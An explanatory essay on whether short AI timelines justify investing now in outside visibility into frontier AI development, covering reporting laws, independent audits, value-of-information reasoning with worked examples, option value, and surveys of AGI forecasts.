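# Do short AI timelines justify investing now in understanding frontier AI development?

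## What the claim says and what it depends on

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. Much of what outsiders would want to know, including what the newest models can do and how staff use them before release, stays inside the companies unless they choose to publish it or a law compels them to. Some researchers, former employees and policymakers think this arrangement is dangerous because AI might change society on a very large scale within a few years. They want governments and the public to commit money, staff time and legal authority now to learning what the companies are building. Others doubt that the knowledge would come early enough, or be clear enough, to change what anybody does.

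### The terms

*Transformative AI* is AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy adopted the phrase in 2016, and Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complained that most people who encounter the definition imagine something far too small. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution was much larger than any caused by the Black Death or the two world wars. A model that drafts good contracts would not qualify. AI that outperformed people in a wide range of jobs might, though *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is far from clear what it would mean for such advances to cause change on that scale. Two people could therefore see the same system and disagree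 about whether a forecast of transformative AI had come true.

*AI timelines* are a person's probabilities for when a stated level of AI will arrive. A timeline is "short" if it gives a substantial chance of arrival within about five years. For example, someone who gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 60% chance by 2050 has a short timeline, even though they think it probably won't arrive by 2031.

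In everyday use, a *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its time. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines the term more precisely, as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. As computing gets cheaper, firms well behind the leaders will cross the computing threshold, so the legal term will cover companies that the everyday term does not.

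*Visibility* is what people outside a frontier developer can learn about its models, their use and the pace of its progress. An inspector who can find out how many experiments the company's AI systems ran last month without human help has much more visibility than someone who sees only a published test score. It also matters who gets the information and how late they get it. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, part of a proposal for a deal between the United States and China on safe AI development, makes separate choices about who may see algorithmic secrets, who has real-time access to data centres, who knows about current training runs, and after what delay. Officials can gain visibility while the public gains none. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a scheme under which developers give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. *Five Questions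 the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the White House intends to keep the framework for this scheme secret.

*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model in its own work, often before or without public release. For example, an engineer might use an unreleased model to write training code for its successor.

*Lead time* is the time between a usable warning and the event it warns of, and *response time* is how long a government or other body needs to turn the warning into an effective measure. A river gauge that gives a town six hours' notice of a flood is useful if evacuation takes four hours, but if it takes ten, the town needs a gauge that warns earlier or a faster evacuation. Legislation is slow. For example, New York enacted its RAISE Act, a safety and transparency law for large frontier developers, in December 2025, but its duties begin only in January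 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The same warning can therefore come too late for a new statute but early enough for a quicker measure, such as repairing a hospital's software.

### Where the argument comes from

The proposal to watch AI development more closely is older than the current worry about short timelines. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, argued that governments should build their own capacity to measure AI. Their examples were technologies already in use, such as facial recognition and deepfakes, which had caught governments off guard after more than a decade of research and development. Officials had inflation figures for managing the economy and traffic data for planning roads, but nothing as systematic for AI. Whittlestone and Clark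 defined *measurement* as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and *monitoring* as measurement continued over time to show changes. For example, a single audit of face-recognition software for racial bias is measurement, while regular tests of every system on the market would be monitoring.

None of this required transformative AI to be close, but it did depend on researchers publishing much of their work. Whittlestone and Clark suggested following the field by counting papers, tracking scores on standard tests and estimating computing power from what researchers wrote. A footnote rules out privileged access to company information, so governments would see what an ordinary customer could, though the proposal left some room for confidential exchanges about emerging security threats. They predicted that without such monitoring, the knowledge gap between government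 and industry would widen, and surprised lawmakers would pass hasty, badly informed laws.

By 2024, proposals had begun to cover information that companies did not publish. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers report safety-critical information to government, the rest of the industry and civil society. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), by Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, appeared the same month. Ball and Kokotajlo still disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor had just vetoed, but both were deeply uncertain about where AI was going. They observed that the leading companies now rarely published their most advanced research, and argued that democratic deliberation is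 impossible when the public has no idea what is being built.

The developers' own warnings added urgency. In 2025 the publication Transformer noted in *We need to know what's happening with AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI both described their models as "on the cusp" of helping non-experts create bioweapons. Disclosure was also getting worse. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information on safety testing, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities and safety tests. Transformer, which discloses Open Philanthropy as its main funder, concluded that without binding regulation, transparency was the only workable check on the companies.

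The most prominent statement so far is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026). It was written by more than twenty people, including the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Clark again. They define an *intelligence explosion* as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They are concerned that it could come about through *AI research automation*, the share of the work of building AI that AI systems do themselves. In this cycle, better systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds still better systems. They call the evidence preliminary and in places mixed, and they list forces that could stop the cycle, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments.

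Visibility is the first of their three priorities for policymakers, ahead of developing ways to steer or constrain an explosion and preparing society to adapt to one. Much of the necessary data exists only inside the companies, because developers use the relevant systems internally first and could automate a large part of their research without any outward sign. In 2026, Clark and his co-authors therefore want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report on their internal research, and even placing outside assessors inside them. This goes much further than Clark and Whittlestone's 2021 proposal, which asked for visibility into what a customer can see.

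### What "investing" can mean

Public measurement is the oldest and least intrusive form. Anyone with the money can buy access to a released model and test it, or track how much computing power goes into training, and a government can pay for regular measurement.

A government can also hire its own technical staff. Whittlestone and Clark preferred this to contracting everything out, since in-house teams would work on questions policymakers have and could advise other departments. They warned that the likely failure is a measurement body with no connection to the officials who make the decisions. In the United States, the natural place for these staff is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models and works on standards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wants the government to give that body enough funding and staff to keep leading on evaluations.

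Reporting laws make developers responsible for supplying information. California requires every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. Large developers must also send the state a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours. The federal government has no equivalent requirements. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* found no broad American legal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour or alarming new capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. Bills in Congress would change that, but Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* still described them as proposals in late November 2026.

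Outside assessors are bodies independent of the developer that examine its models or practices. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. New York has opened a research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced systems and help review the safety frameworks that companies submit. Australia may go further. Its government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate to make frontier companies allow independent evaluation of their models and quickly report incidents to the government. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes, however, that there is no draft law or start date yet.

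"Investing" here covers work that different people pay for. Taxpayers fund a government testing team, while the developer pays for most of an audit. If the audit delays a release, the developer's customers also lose out because they get the product later.

### The argument in four premises

As a case for paying now, the claim comes down to four premises, each with a main objection.

1. *There is a substantial chance of transformative AI soon.* Informed people expect anything from another word processor to machines more capable than humans within the decade, so a sceptic can fairly ask what any particular probability rests on.
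2. *What outsiders can now see is not enough to decide well.* Developers already publish a good deal and some states now compel more, so what officials lack may be the staff or the will to use the facts they have.
3. *More visibility would give warnings early and clear enough to act on.* Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks it may be difficult or impossible to know when AI development will reach a point of no return.
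4. *The gain exceeds the cost.* Disclosure can leak sensitive findings to competitors and to hostile states, as a reader of Transformer's article objected.

The first and third premises are in tension, because short timelines make it more urgent to know what is going on but leave less time to act on it. Suppose transformative AI is two years away and a new inspectorate needs eighteen months to hire people and agree on access. It then has six months to find something, convince a minister and see a measure through. The more confident someone is that AI will transform society very soon, the more reason they have to doubt that a monitoring programme begun today will be useful, unless the response is ready before the warning comes. Chan and colleagues accept this, and argue that progress during an intelligence explosion would be too fast for ordinary policymaking, so governments must prepare measures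 in advance and activate them as evidence arrives.

The strength of the second premise depends on the question being asked. Outsiders can learn a great deal about whether a model now on sale can write malicious software by testing it, but they depend on a company's reports to know how much of its research its AI systems now do. California's quarterly summaries help somewhat, but Chan and colleagues judge that current reporting laws either do not adequately cover the use of AI in a developer's own research or do not specify which indicators to report. The premise therefore looks fairly strong for the narrower question of how much AI contributes to a company's research.

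The argument also depends on some of the four premises more than others. Whittlestone and Clark made their case without the first, arguing that governments need better information about a technology already in wide use. If short timelines turned out to be wrong, the argument would lose its urgency and no longer support some of its more expensive recommendations, but part of it would still hold.

### Three questions that people run together

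A person can consistently support gathering information about frontier AI without supporting restrictions on its development or believing that timelines are short. Ball and Kokotajlo agreed on transparency but disagreed about regulation. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* notes that views differ on whether and when catastrophic risks will arise, and presents disclosure as a way to get evidence on whether further regulation is warranted. Even Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and takes the risk of human extinction seriously, separates keeping the option to restrain AI from using it. His paper is about what governments must do now to still be able to impose limits later if they want to.

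In practice, monitoring AI is harder to separate from restricting it. Barnett himself says that a state needs largely the same infrastructure to slow or steer AI as to halt it. He means tracking AI chips and monitoring data centres, which is much more extensive than requiring incident reports. But even light arrangements can exist alongside controls. Mondaq's *AI: The Washington Report* (2026) describes the federal pre-release scheme as voluntary, under an order that expressly authorises no mandatory licensing. De Mooy writes that while officials were working out that scheme, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. Someone who opposes restrictions therefore has good reason to care who receives the information and what powers they hold.

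Timelines mostly affect how much expense is justified and how quickly to act. In *Import AI 405*, Clark distinguished "no regret" measures such as third-party testing, which help whenever powerful AI arrives, from costly ones such as mandatory testing before release, which he thought one might regret if the short timelines proved wrong.

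## What early information is worth in theory

A warning about AI is worth paying for if somebody would act differently because of it and could do so in time. Decision theorists and economists worked out how to value such information long ago, and their results explain why short timelines strengthen the case for investing now in some situations and weaken it in others.

### What information adds to a decision

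Ronald Howard, who helped found decision analysis, set out the basic idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966). The *value of information* is how much better a decision turns out, on average, when the person has the information before deciding than when they decide without it.

Suppose a fruit grower can cover her trees against frost for $20,000. If the trees freeze uncovered, she loses $100,000, and the chance of frost tonight is 10%. Without a forecast, she should leave them uncovered, because her expected loss is then $10,000, half the price of the covers. A perfect forecast would let her pay for covers only when frost is coming, cutting her expected cost to $2,000, so it is worth $8,000 to her. A forecast that catches only 60% of frosts and wrongly predicts frost on 5% of frost-free nights is worth about $3,900.

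However accurate the forecast is, it is worth nothing if covers cost $120,000, because she would never buy them, or if it arrives at dawn, too late for her to act. Similarly, a minister might learn that a company's AI systems now do most of its research. If the minister would not act differently, or could not act until next year, that knowledge has no value for this decision, though it may help with another one.

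### Waiting before a step that nobody can undo

Unlike the fruit grower's nightly choice, some choices come only once. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that people could develop but never restore. Suppose a dam would bring a net gain of 10 if the valley it floods turns out to be ordinary, but a net loss of 30 if the valley turns out to hold something precious, which has a 20% chance. Building today has an expected value of 2, so a planner who ignores the chance to learn more will build. But if a survey next year will settle the question, and a year's delay reduces the gain from 10 to 9, waiting has an expected value of 7.2. Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of preservation that comes from the chance to learn *quasi-option value*. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since this planner cares only about averages.

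The argument needs uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn before taking it. Developing AI and regulating it may both be irreversible steps, so the argument doesn't automatically favour waiting to develop AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible, and gives the example of money spent on fishing fleets that have no other use. A government that builds a large inspectorate around the wrong kind of AI can't easily undo that either.

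A second complication is that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land, as Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value*. That assumption fits AI poorly, because much of the evidence comes from building and using the systems. For example, nobody can measure how well a model finds software flaws until someone has trained it. Pausing development would therefore delay some of the learning along with the danger.

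In the dam example, one planner both learns and decides. With frontier AI, companies keep building while governments learn, so whether a government still has a choice later depends on what the companies do in the meantime. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that this kind of option value can't exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole. An option is therefore worth little, in this sense, if nobody learns anything useful before it expires. He also found that some of the conclusions need modifying when development is a matter of degree, as AI development is.

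### A worked example

The two ideas combine into a rough formula for the value of starting to monitor now:

> value = sum over arrival periods of [P(arrival) × P(signal detected) × P(response works in time) × loss averted] − cost of false alarms − cost of monitoring

P stands for probability. Each period in which transformative AI might arrive adds a term to the sum, and a term is small if any of its factors is small.

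These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose a successful response averts 5 units of loss and monitoring detects the signal 60% of the time. The third factor is how much *starting now* adds to the chance of success. If AI arrives within a year, it adds 0.1, because there is hardly time to do anything. If AI arrives in one to five years, it adds 0.5. If AI arrives later than that, it adds 0.1, because a government could start a few years from now and do nearly as well.

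Suppose someone gives arrival a probability of 0.1 within a year, 0.3 in years one to five, and 0.6 later or never. Multiplying each probability by the chance of success in that period and adding the results gives (0.1 × 0.1) + (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.6 × 0.1) = 0.22. Multiplying this by 0.6 and by 5 gives a gross value of 0.66. For someone much more worried, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum and the gross value are the same. The second person thinks arrival within five years is twice as likely as the first does, but has no more reason to pay for monitoring.

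Suppose instead that officials have already prepared responses, perhaps by drafting emergency rules and agreeing with hospitals and power companies on which software to repair first. The chance of success within the first year then rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Every case includes an allowance of 0.2 units for false alarms.

| Probability of arrival: within 1 year / years 1 to 5 / later | No response ready: gross value | After false alarms | Response ready: gross value | After false alarms |
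|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

Preparation adds 0.09 for the first person and 0.45 for the second, before subtracting its cost. In this comparison, shorter timelines raise the value of information only if a response is ready. The cost of monitoring still has to be subtracted from every figure.

The two people tie at 0.66 because they differ only in how they divide 0.7 between "within a year" and "later", and starting now helps equally little in both periods. If the first person instead moved 0.3 out of "later" and into years one to five, the gross value with no response ready would rise to 1.02. If the second person moved 0.2 out of years one to five and into "later", it would fall to 0.42. So expecting transformative AI in three years is a good reason to start monitoring, but expecting it in eight months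 is a poor one unless somebody has already worked out what to do.

The result also depends on the detection rate and the size of the loss averted. The example uses one detection rate throughout, although a new team would probably miss more in its first year than in its fourth. If that rate were 0.2 instead of 0.6, the gross value with no response ready would be 0.22, and false alarms would offset nearly all of it. If the loss averted were 50 instead of 5, with the detection rate still at 0.6, the gross value would be 6.6 and the costs would hardly matter. People who are considering human extinction will use a number much larger than 50, which will make almost any programme look worthwhile.

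The 0.4 also applies only if the preparation is finished. A government that starts preparing today can count on finishing within the year only measures that take weeks or months.

### Measures that help on any timeline

Clark's distinction between no-regret and costly measures is one way to proceed without agreeing on the probabilities. Clark's no-regret list, published in March 2025, included independent testing, government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, investment in chip factories and electricity, and better security at the leading developers.

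Clark objected to mandatory testing before release because it adds friction to development, and he feared a backlash like the one over California's SB 1047. He also considered extreme security burdensome, since it would make life unpleasant for developers' staff, slow their progress, and perhaps lead the companies to abandon it after a while. He worried, too, about publicising specific misuses of AI to get policymakers' attention. If the misuse never happens, people may ignore the next warning, and sufficiently vivid publicity may give somebody the idea.

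Both lists include security, one in a moderate form and the other in an extreme form. The lists therefore differ partly in degree, and calling a measure "no-regret" doesn't settle how much of it to implement.

Clark acknowledged that his list of no-regret measures would "almost certainly not" be sufficient if powerful systems arrived towards the end of 2026 or in 2027. In terms of the worked example, the measures help most in the middle years and little in the first.

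If timelines are long, something that will be useful in 2040 may not be worth buying today. A testing team hired now will draw salaries for well over a decade before then, and the tests it writes this year will be obsolete long before it needs them. The team's expertise might last, however. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. (Language models did the primary drafting of the text, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) They recommend investing in technical staff, the ability to evaluate systems and the means to track trends, because these remain useful even if AI comes to work in a fundamentally different way. They contrast these investments with strategies that make sense only on particular timelines, such as aggressive near-term safety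 requirements, which assume short timelines, and a wait-and-see approach to helping displaced workers, which assumes long ones.

Sarma and colleagues also argue that better forecasting is useful even if the best strategy is to be adaptable, because it helps officials decide what to watch and when to revisit a policy that depended on a particular timeline. This is a more modest aim than predicting the date of arrival, and it fits Howard's definition, in which information has value because it changes what someone does next.

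They are less convincing about the shortest timelines to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They note that some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years, in which case much of the preparation they describe may come too late. They think this makes preparation more urgent. That is true of work that people can speed up, but money for an institution that can't be ready in time would do more good if spent on something quicker.

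### Spending heavily on options

A bolder version of the argument comes from Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid overregulating AI for now while building the capacity to regulate it well later. As the institute's announcement puts it, Winter and Bullock rest their case on four assumptions:

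- There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to handle them.
- A technology this important to national security will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Building the institutions for that oversight will take years.

The fourth assumption is the main reason for starting now. Governments need time to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways of testing models and sharing information, and write flexible laws. Winter and Bullock think that if governments begin only once the risks and benefits are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a measured response. They also expect an office that has handled routine reports for several years to make fewer mistakes, and leak less, when an alarming one arrives. They describe the burden on companies as light. Under a federal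 reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later dropped, about five companies would each have sent one email every few months.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, quotes the published version of an essay that urges governments to commit an "extraordinary amount" of funding, work and political influence to this. A preview copy had said "almost unlimited". According to the preview, even if the money for a given measure had a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of some positive effect on the most important invention in history would justify the cost a thousand times over.

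This last argument is weaker than it looks. With a 5% chance of success, a measure breaks even if success is worth 20 times its cost. For the measure to repay its cost a thousand times over, success must be worth 20,000 times the cost. That may be true of a measure that prevents a catastrophe, but "some positive impact" could mean very little. A 5% chance of serious harm would also count just as much against a measure. Winter and Bullock limit the argument to realistic measures that seem likely to have net-positive results, and they take harm to innovation seriously. Even so, the argument would justify a great many measures without showing which to fund first. Sarma and colleagues similarly object that comparing the losses from preparing too little with those from preparing too much can, taken to extremes, justify almost any level of precautionary spending. They add that money spent on speculative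 scenarios isn't available for present problems.

The fourth assumption is also a problem under the shortest timelines, because institutions that take years to build won't be ready for AI that arrives next year. Winter and Bullock's best reply is that a partly prepared government is better than an unprepared one. They compare a last-minute national AI project to a student staying up all night before an exam, and think the project would go better if the government already had some qualified people and useful information. This seems right for staff and information channels, which are useful before they are complete, but less so for an auditing regime that has no legal force until its last rule is in place.

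They accept that most of these measures would be redundant if progress levels off and transformative AI is clearly not coming. In a shorter restatement, Bullock (2026) extends the period to about fifteen years and says the argument is overwhelmingly strong for anyone who sees even a small chance of such systems. But the longer the period, the easier it is to start later. Someone who expects no transformative AI before 2038 could reasonably pay for a small team now and put off the extraordinary spending.

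Another objection is that governments may misuse the capacity once they have it. Winter and Bullock call this giving the government a hammer. They reply that reporting duties, staff and testing are not easily abused, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. Clark agrees with all their recommendations but is less sure about this reply. He notes that a sufficiently motivated government tends to use an authority far more forcefully than its drafters intended. If he is right, the harm from false alarms grows with the government's power to act on them, rather than staying fixed at 0.2.

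### Options that lapse

The objection that waiting is cheaper assumes that a government can do later whatever it can do now. Barnett mainly argues against that assumption in his paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He lists fifteen developments that would make restraint harder and rates how easily people could reverse each one. He considers four reversible, including the growing political influence of AI companies, and six difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to untracked places. He considers the other five almost impossible to reverse, including both the training and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

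Training such a model is hard to undo because the model is easy to copy. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. The best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves many copies on different machines. Even if a company deleted every copy, it could not prove this to a rival country.

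Better training methods erode the option more gradually. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold each year. Suppose that training some dangerous model would take 100,000 chips today. A training run of the same length would take about 400 chips after five years at the slower rate, or fewer than 30 after two years at the faster rate. Monitoring large data centres would then do little to help a government prevent such training.

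If Barnett is right, the 0.1 for late arrival in the worked example is too low, because starting later is a poor substitute for starting now. With no response ready, raising it to 0.3 makes the gross value 1.02 for the person with the longer timeline and 0.78 for the person with the shorter one. So the argument from lapsing options can give people with long timelines more reason to act now than people with short ones, because they expect to need the option later, when it may no longer be available.

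Some measures taken now may not preserve the option. Knowing where the chips are won't stop researchers from finding ways to use fewer of them. Barnett accepts that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably also require limits on research, a much bigger step than monitoring.

The shortest timelines are also a problem for his proposals. He wants future chips to carry tamper-resistant devices that reveal their location, and he wants better ways of checking what chips are doing. Someone still has to develop these and get them into new hardware, so they will come too late if a dangerous model exists a year from now. Asking companies to report their models' capabilities could begin sooner.

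Barnett's uncertainty about points of no return also limits what monitoring can do. He says that nobody knows how to measure whether a system could set off the development of dangerous successors by itself, and that people may recognise a threshold only after passing it. In the formula, this means a low chance of detecting the signal. He concludes that governments should act early rather than wait for clearer signs. That is a good argument for keeping options open but a weaker one for relying on warnings, and the two compete for the same money. He still wants governments to track capabilities through compulsory reports and perhaps resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. But he concedes that test results are hard to translate into a level of risk.

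### Acting before the evidence is in

These disagreements are instances of *Collingridge's dilemma*, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy and daily life depend on it so much that changing it is slow and expensive. Barnett's list includes an example of this late stage, as he expects restraint to become harder as society comes to depend on AI.

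California's SB 1047 shows how quickly an early rule can become outdated. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, a threshold Winter and Bullock think was sensible in the summer of 2024. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but it is so far below the threshold that California would have had to pass a new law almost at once if the governor had not vetoed the bill.

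The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, calls the corresponding problem for AI the "evidence dilemma". As *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) summarizes it, acting too early may entrench weak or badly calibrated measures, while waiting for fuller evidence may leave societies exposed to harm. Xavier recommends that institutions agree on "if-then" triggers in advance. For example, if a certain capability or pattern of incidents appears, independent review or tighter access controls would begin automatically.

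Monitoring is an attempt to escape the dilemma by learning about a technology while it is still easy to change. It should work better for effects that testers can observe before release, such as whether a model writes malicious software, than for effects that emerge only with wide use, such as what happens to schools when every pupil has the model. Nobody could have foreseen the suburbs by inspecting an early car engine. Collingridge's own advice, to favour decisions that people can easily correct if they prove mistaken, is more useful for these later effects.

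If-then triggers are also the most direct answer to very short timelines, because officials do the slow work of agreeing on a response before they need it. In the worked example, this raises the first 0.1 to 0.4. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the trigger while still ignorant, and may choose one as poor as SB 1047's cost limit. That risk grows under long timelines, since a trigger written today might have to suit systems built fifteen years from now. An agency would have to revise it regularly, which is another continuing cost.

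Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell describe a more specific problem in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). If legislators refuse to regulate AI until they have strong evidence of harm, but much of that evidence is inside the companies and no rule obliges them to share it, the legislators may wait indefinitely. Casper and his co-authors point out that in the debates over tobacco and fossil fuels, calls for more evidence served to delay regulation and protect the industries. They argue that AI regulation should first aim to help people identify and study the risks, and that rules which produce evidence need less evidence to justify them than rules which limit what companies may do.

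The theory of value of information supports them, up to a point. If a reporting duty turns out to be pointless, the companies have wasted some staff time and the legislature can repeal it, whereas a pointless ban may have kept useful products from the public for years. It therefore makes sense to ask for stronger evidence before a ban. But this reasoning depends on how much harm a mistaken rule does, and some rules that produce evidence have serious drawbacks. Mandatory testing before release produces a lot of evidence but can also delay a product by months. Clark put it among the measures he might regret, whereas a web draft by Winter and Bullock lists mandatory government testing among the capacities to build. The principle that Casper and his colleagues propose doesn't settle that disagreement, because the measure belongs to both of their categories.

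The objection that waiting is cheaper is fairly weak against rules that produce evidence. Seeing a trend requires figures from before it began, and nobody in 2035 will be able to measure how much of a company's research AI systems did in 2026 unless the company kept records. Keeping records costs far less than paying government experts to analyse them, so someone with long timelines could support record-keeping now and postpone the analysis. Someone who expects transformative AI within three years would need to fund both immediately and know what the experts are supposed to do if the figures look bad.

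## What forecasts and surveys say about how soon

The argument's first premise is that transformative AI has a substantial chance of arriving soon. Forecasters usually estimate when AI will outperform people at some range of tasks, rather than when it will transform society. Task performance is easier to judge, but it leaves open how much society would change as a result.

### The main forecasts

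The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the most carefully specified recent forecast. It reports the views that a standing panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defines AGI strictly, as a system that is on sale and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The system must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

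Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, though medians don't multiply exactly. The chance by 2031 must be lower, possibly much lower.

Panel members also judged how much AI would matter by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10. This question is closer to transformative AI than the one about AGI, and the probability is noticeably higher. That may be partly because a few very confident people can raise an average while barely moving a median. It may also be because AI could transform society without beating top professionals at every desk job.

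AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked a much larger group. For its latest survey, described in the Hungarian business news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading venues in 2023 and analysed 1,580 responses. These researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The corresponding year was 2061 in the first survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

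Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, have moved even further. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait for AGI there fell from 50 years to five, counting from 2025, even for definitions that include robotics.

Individual forecasters have revised their dates in both directions. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, most of the people it follows moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025 several moved them later, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. From January to April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. The AI Futures Project's model forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", a narrower milestone than AGI. Such a system would be so useful that the leading company would rather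 dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

Scott Alexander, another co-author of *AI 2027*, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that he sees a 25% chance that by 2027 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045.

Frontier developers are openly trying to automate their own research, and many of their employees expect to succeed soon. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, while only 5% of American workers expected this of their own jobs.

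A poll from the same month gives still earlier dates, but it is weak evidence. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October. Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. Yet 52% said reaching AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough.

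| Source and date | Who answered | What has to happen | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI experts on its panel | AI on sale outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024, in Portfolio | 1,580 published AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
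| The same survey | The same group of researchers | People could automate every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
| Astral Codex Ten | Scott Alexander | AI is intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 |
| Cybernews, October 2026, in Playtech | 103 researchers | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person | 22% say it exists already |
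| Sacher and colleagues, October 2026 | Anthropic staff and American adults | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% of staff and 39% of adults expect it by 2030 |

These answers concern different abilities, so they shouldn't be averaged. AI could make a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize and still be unable to run a payroll department, so the first and last rows of the table could both be right.

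### How far to trust them

Wording a question differently can shift the answer by decades. Respondents to AI Impacts' survey expected every occupation to be automated 56 years after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. This is odd, since a machine that can do every task in a job can presumably do the job. AI Impacts' researchers don't know why the gap is so large. Sarma and colleagues say that framing the same definition differently can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

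Readers can also mistake what a survey measured. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict what share of their panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the rapid scenario as AI that can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The experts predicted 23%, but the institute's original wording made this look like a 23% chance of rapid progress. If every expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", they might all be nearly certain that most of the panel would not. The institute corrected its wording after critics pointed this out.

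Large surveys are also slow. AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so the results reflect what researchers thought before most of today's leading models existed. AI Impacts also thinks its sample probably includes too few people from frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it sampled from.

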